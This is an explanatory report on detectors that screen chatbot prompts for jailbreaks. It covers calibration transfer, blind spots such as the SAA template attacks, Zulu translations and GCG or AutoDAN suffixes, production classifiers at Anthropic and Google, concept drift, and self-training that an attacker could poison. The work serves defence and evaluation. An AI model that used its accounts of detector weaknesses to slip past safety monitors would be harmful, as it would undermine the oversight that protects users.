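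## Do detectors keep their accuracy on real users' traffic?

The owner of a detector usually sets its threshold from a budget for false alarms, such as flagging at most 5% of harmless prompts. To do this, the owner scores a sample C of harmless prompts and chooses the value that only 5% of them exceed. For a budget α, the threshold is

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C})

where s(x) is the score of prompt x, and Q₁₋α is the quantile with a share 1 − α of the scores at or below it. With 200 prompts and a budget of 5%, the threshold goes between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

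The false-positive rate will stay near 5% only if future prompts resemble the sample. Suppose the sample's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which puts the threshold at about 1.64. If real users' harmless prompts have the same spread but score 0.7 higher on average, the detector will flag about 17% of them. Testing it on more prompts from the original source wouldn't reveal this, because the rate there would still be 5%.

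Researchers often calibrate detectors on datasets like Dolly, which consists of tidy, self-contained instructions. Real users also paste in code, write half-finished sentences and start role-play games. In *Beyond AUROC*, Mohammad Tehabsim and colleagues at the University at Albany measured how well a threshold set on one kind of prompt keeps its intended false-positive rate on the other. They call this calibration transfer. They tested four detectors that use a chatbot's internal computations and one that uses only the text. The chatbots were Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, in versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the attacks came from twelve published families.

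### The detectors

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, introduced MTK. It compares each new prompt with 800 harmless and 800 plainly harmful reference prompts. At every layer of the chatbot, it sorts all 1,600 by how close their last-token hidden states are to the new prompt's, and averages the ranks of the *k* nearest harmless ones:

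r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful reference prompts that are closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. MTK uses k = 10, but as a smaller example, if k = 3 and the nearest harmless prompts rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, then the m values are 0, 1 and 3, and r = 2 + 4/3 = 3.33. Each layer gives one value of r. An isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate one example from the rest, then flags prompts whose values of r across layers are unusual for a harmless prompt.

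*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) detects harmful prompts using gradients, which measure how a small change in each of the model's weights would affect the probability of a given reply. It pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient. In some parts of the model, harmful prompts produce gradients that point in similar directions. Xie and colleagues located those parts with only two safe and two unsafe prompts. A new prompt's score is the average cosine similarity between its gradients in those parts and the gradients of the unsafe examples.

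Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) built *HiddenDetect* to look for signs that a chatbot is about to refuse. They designed it for chatbots that accept images, and Tehabsim and colleagues adapted it to text. It converts the last token's hidden state at each layer into scores for words, similar to the method He and colleagues used in *JailbreakLens*. It then measures the cosine similarity between those scores and a list of refusal words, such as "sorry" and "cannot", and adds up the similarities over the layers that best separate safe prompts from unsafe ones.

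The fourth detector is a linear probe, a logistic regression on one layer's hidden states. Tehabsim and colleagues trained it on the same 1,600 reference prompts that MTK uses, which include plain harmful requests but no jailbreaks. The text-only baseline, windowed perplexity, checks for stretches of text that a language model predicts poorly.

### From tidy prompts to real ones

In their main test, Zhang and colleagues set MTK's threshold using 200 Dolly prompts. With Llama 2, MTK caught 95% of GCG attacks and flagged 5% of harmless prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues nearly reproduced this result, catching 92.9% of attacks and flagging close to 5% of other Dolly prompts. But when they applied the Dolly threshold to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of them, depending on the chatbot.

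The other detectors had similar problems. The table shows the range across the four chatbots. For the last two columns, Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on real users' prompts from ToxicChat instead and averaged the detection rates across the twelve attack families.

| Detector | ToxicChat FPR with a 5% Dolly threshold | Mean AUROC | Attacks caught, 5% budget | Attacks caught, 1% budget |
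|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, so some of the excess false positives could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that the measured false-positive rate would exceed about 9% by chance alone only one time in twenty. The rate was higher than that for 16 of the 20 combinations of detector and chatbot. MTK's false-positive rate was also lower when they calibrated the detector on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, so the source of the prompts mattered more than their number.

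When the test was repeated on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded the limit on false positives. Removing "harmless" prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases made little difference, though subtler jailbreaks could have remained and been counted as false positives.

Another problem affected only MTK and the probe. Dolly supplied 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts and also the calibration prompts. The two sets didn't share any prompts, but the calibration prompts still got unusually low scores, which made the threshold too low for prompts from other sources. A similar overlap affects another of Zhang and colleagues' results, that MTK flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. They tested this on OR-Bench, which had also supplied 200 of the reference prompts. Their main AUROC results used harmless prompts from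 ToxicChat, so they don't have this problem.

Calibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-positive rate on other ToxicChat prompts to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but it also lowered the detection rate. The linear probe on Llama 2 caught 95.4% of attacks with the Dolly threshold and 70.5% with the ToxicChat threshold. On Vicuna, its rate fell from 76.5% to 40.3%. A detector may therefore reach the detection rate measured with a Dolly threshold only by flagging a sixth or a fifth of real users' harmless prompts.

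### How a high AUROC can go with few detections

A 5% false positive rate is still far too high for a large service. At 1%, the best result among the four internal detectors came from the linear probe on Llama 3, which caught 41.6% of attacks on average and had a mean AUROC of 0.938. On the same chatbot, MTK had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC would have picked the one that caught less than half as many attacks.

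A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no attacks at a strict threshold. An AUROC of 0.94 means that, on average, 6% of harmless prompts score higher than an attack, so a typical attack can score just below a threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts.

Something very close to this happened with SAA, a family of attacks that puts a request into a fixed template and adds an optimised suffix. MTK on Llama 2 had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA. At the calibrated threshold, it flagged 5.4% of the harmless ToxicChat prompts but only 11.4% of the SAA attacks. At a slightly lower threshold, it flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts and all of the attacks. The test used 500 harmless prompts, so the lower threshold raised the number of false alarms only from 27 to 38.

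The attacks must all have had nearly the same score, which makes sense because they share a template and, in the published set, a request. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant catching about 72% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. AUROC doesn't distinguish between these cases or show whether a small change to the threshold would help. Such a change would help on Llama 2, but Tehabsim and colleagues regard the failure on Llama 3 as more stable. There, MTK caught 0.2% of SAA attacks despite an AUROC of 0.918.

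On the replacement set, which has 850 different requests, MTK caught 11.2% with Llama 2, 0.7% with Llama 3, 1.8% with Vicuna and 99.9% with Mistral. A single odd request therefore probably doesn't explain MTK's failures with the first three models.

The detectors also miss most prompts from some other families. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector with a chatbot, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable family at the 5% budget, despite an AUROC of 0.85 or more on that family. Without SAA, the count falls to nine, and in eight of those the family was harmful requests translated into Zulu.

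In some simpler failures, the detector ranks the attacks badly. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama 3, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. It measures signs of refusal, which an effective jailbreak suppresses. Jiang and colleagues themselves found that jailbreaks weaken these signs and delay them to later layers.

Windowed perplexity, the crudest method in the study, caught every SAA attack on three of the four chatbots, even with a 1% budget, because the attacks' suffixes are such unusual text. It did poorly on fluent attacks, so it can't replace the other methods, but adding it would take little compute.

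These comparisons are a weak basis for ranking the detectors. GradSafe's developers built it for Llama 2, and Tehabsim and colleagues ported it to the other chatbots. The averages also give a persuasion family with 19 prompts the same weight as one with 500. The actual false-positive rates also differed from the nominal 1%. MTK's best result, 36.9% on Vicuna, came with a false-positive rate of 2.0%, while the probe's 41.6% came with a rate of 0.4%, so the probe's lead may be larger than it looks.

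A missed attack also doesn't always cause harm. When Tehabsim and colleagues read 40 answers that an automatic judge had labelled harmful, only three contained information that someone could act on. But they tested only published attacks, and attackers who tune their prompts against a particular detector evade it more often than these tests show.

### Adding examples of a missed family

MTK's isolation forest flags prompts that look unusual compared with harmless ones, and having many harmful reference prompts nearby is only one way to look unusual. On Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, SAA attacks had *fewer* harmful reference prompts among their nearest neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did. An obvious remedy is to add some SAA-like prompts to the harmful references.

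Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with SAA-like prompts that were not in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful requests. They refitted the forest and recalibrated the threshold to 5% each time.

| Chatbot | SAA caught, original | SAA caught, SAA-like added | Other families, original | Other families, control | Other families, SAA-like added |
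|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 100% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 49.2% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama 3 and Vicuna, adding the new examples raised detection of SAA from almost nothing to 100%, but detection of the other eleven families fell by six or seven points. On Llama 2, detection of the other families fell by about five points, but it fell as much in the control, so the SAA-like examples probably didn't cause the drop. On Mistral, adding examples of SAA made the detector worse at catching SAA and nearly useless against everything else. The paper doesn't explain why, though SAA attacks on Mistral already had more harmful neighbours than harmless prompts did, so there was less to fix.

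A detector's owner who adds examples of a newly discovered attack should retest the detector on every attack family, not just the new one. In a vector database of attacks with a fixed threshold, a new example can add matches but not remove them, whereas in MTK a new reference prompt can change the ranks of all prompts, including harmless ones.

The random choice of reference prompts can greatly change a detector's results. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the references on Mistral and changed nothing else, MTK's detection rate for SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. Some of the variation came from badly formatted data. On Llama 2, three such items in one source of harmful prompts had hidden states close to those of SAA attacks, and the AUROC for SAA was higher when a random draw included more of them.

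Zhang and colleagues' code fixes one random seed for each chatbot, which determines the reference prompts, the test attacks and the forest. When compared with about 50 other seeds, the released seed had the highest mean AUROC on three chatbots and the second highest on Llama 2. If the seeds had been picked blindly, the chance of them ranking this high on all four chatbots would be about one in three million. Tehabsim and colleagues don't suggest a reason, but results from the released seeds are best treated as close to the top of MTK's range.

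### What Anthropic reports from production

Companies that run large chatbots report much lower rates of false alarms. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that combines a linear probe with a fine-tuned classifier. They ran it on live traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything, and found that it would have refused 0.05% of queries.

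That figure is a share of all queries, including any real attacks. But if nearly all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than 0.05%, a twentieth of the strictest budget in *Beyond AUROC*.

The probe doesn't achieve this alone. It screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to the second stage, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores (before they are squeezed into probabilities) as

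z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

and refuses if the result is too high. The probe's own flag rate is thus about the same as the 5% budget in the academic studies. The second stage clears about 99% of what the probe flags. A detector with a false-positive rate of 5% can be perfectly good as a first screen, provided it rarely misses an attack, because the second stage never receives the ones it lets through.

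The arrangement also takes little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. Their first system increased the computation needed to run the chatbot by about 23%. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for the new system.

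The probe gives a score at each token while the chatbot is replying, which creates a difficulty in training. The labels apply to whole exchanges, so the harmless opening of a harmful exchange has the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues first average the scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that a single odd token can't trigger a refusal. They then weight the penalty at each position t by

wₜ = exp(zₜ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T)

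where z is the averaged score, u runs over all the positions and T is a constant, which they set to 1. If an exchange had just two positions, with scores of 3 and −2, the first would get 99.3% of the weight. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange is expensive. Using both changes worked better than using either one.

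Anthropic paid people to attack the system as a test. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. No attack got detailed answers to all eight. Testing of an older system found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find about four, and the chance of finding at most one would be around 12%. The newer system is therefore plausibly, but not certainly, harder to break, especially as the rewards and the questions had also changed.

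The refusal rate is low partly because the system looks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and most users never mention anything of the kind. If 1% of queries were about chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on those, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of those queries were refused.

In July 2026, Montti reported in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* that the model's new classifier might produce false positives.

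### Long prompts and long conversations at Google

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. False alarms are hard to avoid on this subject because a security engineer and a criminal may ask nearly the same question. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini, but the paper mainly reports error rates on test sets, not a refusal rate in production.

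Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on several validation sets, rather than fixing a false-positive rate in advance. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless questions about security 2. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. The validation and test prompts come from different sources, so the test also measures how well the threshold transfers.

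The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They were mostly code, with a harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last block of code. The table shows error rates in percent. All the probes use hidden states from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The last row gives the error rates for the same model when it reads each prompt and gives a verdict.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed |
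|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
| The same, highest-scoring tokens only | 1.9 | 44.0 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Attention probe, best window of 10 tokens | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

The linear probe worked acceptably on short prompts but missed nearly every long attack, probably because it averages over all tokens and a short request barely changes an average over 900,000 of them. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but this wasn't enough to fix the problem. Using only the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack, but it also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, since a long prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to produce a false alarm.

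Kramár and colleagues compromised by taking a weighted average within each window of 10 tokens and using the highest average. This method missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, although they trained it only on short prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts gave similar error rates but cost 22 times as much.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult. The training data included some, but the chosen probe still missed 26.3% of attacks that began innocently and became harmful later. It also flagged 11.5% of harmless conversations about security (apparently seven of only 61, judging by the percentages). Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer attacks but flagged 19.7% of the harmless conversations, so the problem isn't limited to probes. Both missed many harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories (42.5% for the probe and 20.7% for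 Flash).

Kramár and colleagues, like Anthropic, got their best results by combining a probe with a language model. The probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe by itself costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

### Why the companies' detectors do better

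The differences lie mostly in what the developers had to work with. None of this shows that the companies have found a better kind of detector. A linear probe is the main component of Anthropic's first stage and also one of the detectors that did badly in *Beyond AUROC*.

The academic probe was trained on 1,600 public examples covering every sort of harm, and had to recognise jailbreaks without having seen any in training. Anthropic's classifiers are trained on large numbers of examples that a language model generates from a constitution, a written list of what is and isn't allowed on one subject. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper also describes altering these examples to add variety and drawing on large pools of harmless text. Google's training data included real user traffic, and cybersecurity specialists wrote or selected the attacks and the harmless questions that resemble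 them. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best on validation data. This is legitimate because the final test uses other data.

Anthropic's probe also uses every layer of a much larger model. It uses the chatbot's reply too, so an innocent-looking request can still trigger a refusal once the answer becomes dangerous.

The companies can also calibrate on real users' prompts. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three earlier systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of queries. The thresholds did not transfer exactly, but the error was harmless because the systems refused fewer queries than intended. Similarly, Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds transfer better between two collections of real users' prompts than from Dolly to either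 of them.

Strict budgets also require large samples. When a service sets the threshold for a budget α using n harmless prompts, about αn of them lie above it, and the false-positive rate has a typical relative error of about 1/√(αn). With 1,000 prompts and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold depends on a single prompt, and the true rate could easily be double the intended one or close to zero. With 100,000 prompts, about 100 lie above the threshold and the typical error is 10%. ToxicChat has only about 10,000 prompts, whereas a busy service collects 100,000 in hours. The service doesn't need to label them, because a few attacks among them will mostly push the threshold up, so the detector will flag slightly fewer harmless prompts than the budget allows and miss a few more attacks.

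## How quickly do detectors go out of date, and does retraining help?

Even a threshold set on a service's own traffic fits only the period that traffic came from. Attackers invent new jailbreaks and abandon old ones, while ordinary users start using chatbots for new tasks and change how they write to them. Security researchers call this concept drift. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) defines it as a change over time in the joint distribution of features and labels, which makes a deployed classifier less accurate.

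A random split hides drift, because it puts some of the newest prompts in the training set. To measure drift, researchers need dated prompts and a test set entirely newer than the training set. Most jailbreak datasets have no dates, so Piet and colleagues built one with dates.

### Dating the jailbreaks

JailbreaksOverTime has about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks simulate how people used JailbreakChat, the website where users voted on wrappings. Piet and colleagues took 188 archived snapshots of the site and kept 76 wrappings that work in a single message and have a blank for any request. They dated each wrapping's appearance to the day it received the most net votes.

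They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. About half of the draws simulate novices, who pick a wrapping with a probability proportional to its net votes. The rest simulate experienced users, who follow trends and pick a wrapping with a probability proportional to how fast its votes are rising. Suppose one wrapping has 300 votes and gains 1 that day, while another has 100 and gains 9. A novice has a 25% chance of picking the second, and an experienced user has a 90% chance.

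The other 900 or so jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, which contains 2,674 distinct prompts labelled as jailbreaks. Piet and colleagues accepted only about 940 (35%) of these as wrappings that work with any request. Most of the rest were role-play scenarios written for a single purpose. NVIDIA's detector and others trained on the original labels therefore learned a much broader definition of a jailbreak.

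Piet and colleagues added a different harmful request to each wrapping that had no payload, so that a detector couldn't score well by memorising requests. The harmless prompts come from WildChat. To find jailbreaks hidden among them, the researchers ran every prompt through a Mistral model, read the 1,200 that drew toxic answers, and found 54 jailbreaks. Any jailbreaks that failed against Mistral could still be in the data, labelled "harmless".

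### Nine months without retraining

Piet and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the first month of data and tested it on the next nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the end.

The detector clearly got worse, but the curve is a weak basis for predicting how quickly another detector will get worse. The dataset has about 390 jailbreaks a month, so a 5.5% miss rate is roughly 21 prompts. Since the same 76 wrappings supply most of the data, those misses could come from only two or three wrappings.

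The low error rates probably also make the detector look better than it is. Nearly all the jailbreaks come from two collections and nearly all the harmless prompts from a third, so the detector could score well by recognising where a prompt came from. All the jailbreaks are single messages that people wrote by hand in 2023, and Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector. An attacker who tests prompts against it could make it go out of date much faster.

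### Training a detector on its own labels

The obvious remedy is to have people label each week's prompts and retrain, but this is expensive. Piet and colleagues tried self-training, in which the detector supplies the labels:

1. Train a detector on one month of prompts labelled by people.
2. Let it label every prompt that arrives in the next week.
3. Add those prompts to the training set, treating the labels as correct.
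4. Retrain on everything collected so far, and use the new detector for the following week.

| Detector | Jailbreaks caught, 1% FPR | Jailbreaks caught, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

At the stricter setting, self-training cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3%, the same share as training with correct labels. On the imagined service with 1,000 attacks a day, the detector would miss 3 a day instead of 42.

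A detector can learn new signs of an attack by retraining on its own predictions. Suppose it has learned that telling a chatbot it has no rules is a sign of an attack. A new jailbreak makes the same claim inside a bedtime story. The detector flags it because of the claim, and after retraining it treats the bedtime story as a sign too. The retrained detector then catches a later version that keeps the story but drops the claim, which the original detector would miss.

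If the version without the claim had appeared first, the detector would have labelled it harmless, and retraining would have reinforced the mistake.

### Why the drift has to be slow

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, proved a limit on how much damage one round of self-training can do. Their classifiers are linear, and they keep the weights small so that the boundary stays at a distance of about γ from most examples. The loss L is between 0 and 1 and penalises examples that are on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. If no example has to move further than ρ between one period and the next, and there are unlimited unlabelled examples, then

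L_new ≤ 2 / (1 − ρ/γ) × L_old + α

where α is the lowest loss that any classifier of this kind can achieve on the new data. The proof needs ρ < γ, because then an example that was safely on the correct side can't cross the boundary in one step. It also assumes that the share of attacks stays the same.

If ρ is half of γ and α is 0, the limit quadruples at each step, so a loss of 0.002 could become 0.008, then 0.032, 0.128 and 0.512. Kumar and colleagues show that errors really can grow exponentially in bad cases, although *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) later proved a much better limit under weaker assumptions. Piet and colleagues' detector was retrained nearly forty times without errors growing like this, probably in part because the first month's correct labels stayed in the training set.

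The theory also defines "slow" more precisely. Kumar and colleagues trained a classifier to identify gender in American school portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was 98% accurate on other photos from those years but 75% accurate on photos from 1969 to 1973. Self-training directly on the newest photos raised accuracy on them to 77%, while self-training gradually, through the intervening years in order, raised it to 84%. Gradual self-training didn't help when they created the intermediate steps by mixing in a growing share of the newest photos.

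New jailbreaks spread more like the photos in that last experiment. A new wrapping is already complete when it first appears, and then it gains users. Even if its popularity rises gradually, self-training works only if the wrapping resembles one that the detector already recognises. Most wrappings on JailbreakChat evidently did, but machine-optimised attacks don't. In tests by Piet and colleagues, the self-trained detector caught 10% of successful attacks made with AutoDAN and 14% of those made with GCG.

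Self-training was also less reliable when it started with less labelled data. With one week of labelled data instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining. Retraining every two months instead of every week lowered the self-trained detector's rate to 96.3%. Self-training also did worse when it used only the half of the new prompts that the detector was least sure about, even with a full month of labels, because the detector is most likely to mislabel those prompts. Piet and colleagues ran each variation only once, so differences of a percentage point or less may be noise.

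### Does self-training work with a frozen encoder?

Piet and colleagues' main detector is fine-tuned, but they also tried a classifier on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter Llama, which is closer to the detectors this report mainly covers. They compared it with a fine-tuned TinyLlama, which is about a third of the size. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

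| Detector | Never retrained | Own labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fine-tuned | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| TinyLlama, fine-tuned | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Frozen Llama with a trained classifier | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

When retrained on correct labels, the classifier that used the frozen model's embeddings did as well as the fine-tuned model, so those embeddings contained the information needed to recognise the new jailbreaks. Retraining it on labels it had predicted itself made it slightly worse than leaving it unchanged.

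Kumar and colleagues' theory suggests a reason. A linear classifier already fits all of its own labels. Unless something limits the size of its weights, it can reduce the training loss just by scaling them all up, which makes it more confident without changing any prediction. Fine-tuning can also reduce the loss by moving the embeddings of new prompts, and similar prompts that the detector would have missed may move with them. This explanation is untested here, and TinyLlama's small gain shows that fine-tuning doesn't guarantee success. Still, the headline result may not apply to a detector with a frozen encoder, so its owner probably needs some labels from people or another system.

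### Trying a suspicious wrapping on other requests

Piet and colleagues' second method, active monitoring, can supply labels without relying on what earlier attacks looked like. A general-purpose jailbreak works for many requests, so the system tests any prompt that gets a harmful answer. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it, and the system tries that text with ten other harmful requests that a chatbot normally refuses. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt a jailbreak.

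The chatbot sometimes ignores the substituted request and answers the original one ten times. Counting kinds of harm, and not just harmful answers, reveals this because all ten answers contain the same kind of harm.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all jailbreaks, because it doesn't flag those that drew a harmless answer. That is worse than the self-trained detector's 0.2%, but active monitoring caught 51% of the successful AutoDAN attacks and 79% of the successful GCG attacks. It could also catch about 43% of the jailbreaks that the self-trained detector missed.

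The method needs the chatbot's answer and up to ten more answers for each suspicious prompt, so it is more useful for finding new attacks than for blocking them. Its false-positive rate is also too high to train on its labels directly, so Piet and colleagues suggest having analysts check what it finds.

### What can a detector learn from one example?

Once an analyst has confirmed a new attack, the detector's owner may have only one or two examples of it. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well defences adapt to new attacks from a few examples. They gave each defence between one and 25 successful examples of each of six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and conversations that escalate over several turns. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each strategy with other harmful requests, a step they call proliferation.

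They measured how often later attacks still succeeded, using either the same strategy or a variant of it. For example, a defence given requests in a Caesar cipher or ASCII codes might then be tested on requests in Morse code. With one example per strategy, fine-tuning Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter safety classifier, cut the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and of the variants by 93.6%.

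Peng and colleagues also tested the standard embedding method, a logistic regression on frozen embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2. It reduced the success of both groups of attacks, but its performance dropped more on the variants than the fine-tuned guard's did. Across both groups, adding the imitations cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard from 12% to about 1.3%, but only roughly halved it against the embedding classifier.

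This suggests that a detector built on a small frozen encoder learns less from a new attack, but it doesn't show that freezing is the reason. Llama Guard 2 is hundreds of times larger than MiniLM, had already been trained to recognise harmful requests, and can read prompts of about 8,000 tokens. MiniLM normally cuts prompts off after 256 tokens, which would remove most of a long conversation. Training a logistic regression on Llama Guard 2's hidden states would give a fairer comparison.

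The variants were also not entirely new, since all the harmful requests in both training and testing came from AdvBench. All the harmless prompts came from WildChat, so a classifier could do well partly by recognising AdvBench's style. Some of the imitations were also faulty. One was supposed to ask for a bomb but asked how to build a device that warns a community of emergencies. Training on it as a jailbreak trains the detector to flag a harmless request.

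Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, report even faster learning. Their guard is a fine-tuned GPT-2 with 137 million parameters. They update it one prompt at a time with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Across ten kinds of attack, the guard reached its best detection rate after a median of two updates, though it took longer on the Base64 and Zulu attacks.

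However, all the update prompts were attacks, so the guard could have learned to flag too much. Yang and colleagues checked for this with 314 safe and 640 unsafe prompts in ordinary English. The guard's F1 was 0.85 after LoRA updates and 0.80 after updating all the weights. They describe the lower score as forgetting, but a detector that flagged all 954 prompts would also have an F1 of 0.80, so updating all the weights may have taught the guard to flag nearly everything. LoRA avoided this on ordinary English. The test had no harmless prompts in Base64 or Zulu, so the LoRA-updated guard may still flag anything in those forms, as Akhi's detector did.

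### Updating a detector in production

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese security company Sangfor, gives the most detailed account of updating a commercial detector, a 1.7-billion-parameter guard. When analysts confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples, language models generate about 4,000 training prompts, half of them harmless. For a new jailbreak technique, the harmless prompts are written in the same unusual form as the attacks. The *AdaptiveGuard* updates lacked harmless prompts of this kind.

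The guard that Sangfor deployed in March 2026 caught 97.4% of role-play attacks but flagged 66.9% of the harmless prompts in the same test set. After the update, it caught 97.7% of the attacks and flagged 1.7% of the harmless prompts. Drift can therefore appear as false alarms as well as missed attacks, and an owner who tracked only the detection rate would not have noticed the false alarms.

Between April and June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language with little training data, because the models that generate the examples are also weak in such languages. Before releasing an update, the system checks that F1 hasn't fallen by more than five points on any earlier threat, since adding examples of one family can weaken detection of others. Ming and colleagues kept the human confirmation step to make it hard for attackers to poison the training data.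 Self-training has no such check, so an attacker could send many prompts that the detector wrongly labels harmless and train it to ignore a wrapping.

*DARWIN* (2026) describes a guard that trains continually against an attack program that also evolves. The guard caught an average of 95.0% of unsafe prompts across nine benchmarks, but this figure doesn't account for safe prompts it wrongly flagged. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alarm for deciding when to update, which sounds when a stream of attacks matches no known source.

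### How much does a frozen encoder save?

A vector database is the easiest detector to update, since it needs no retraining. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) partly automates the updates. When its prompt check misses a jailbreak that its answer check catches, the system saves the prompt as a candidate for its database.

Refitting a logistic regression takes little more work. With MiniLM embeddings, it means fitting 385 numbers, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The owner also has to embed the new prompts, but only once. At the speeds that Reimers and Gurevych measured for short sentences, embedding 6,000 prompts would take about 3 seconds on a graphics processor and 72 seconds without one. Long prompts would take longer, but probably only minutes.

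Fine-tuning the encoder takes far more computation than keeping it frozen, because the encoder has to process the whole training set again each time. If the prompts in JailbreaksOverTime arrived at an even rate, retraining weekly on all the prompts so far would process about half a million prompts over the ten months, even with a single pass each time. A frozen encoder would process each of the 23,550 prompts once. Yang and colleagues took 1.5 hours on one graphics processor to train their small guard initially, and Sangfor takes about six hours on eight high-end processors for each update.

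The saving in time is smaller than these figures suggest, because training is only part of an update. Sangfor's usual 16-hour update takes about two hours of human work, five hours of generating examples, three hours of checking them and six hours of training. (Two of the six updates that Ming and colleagues describe needed a further training stage and took 24 hours.) With a frozen encoder, the 16 hours would fall to about ten. The company's older manual process took 40 to 90 hours, so automating data preparation saved more time than freezing the encoder would.

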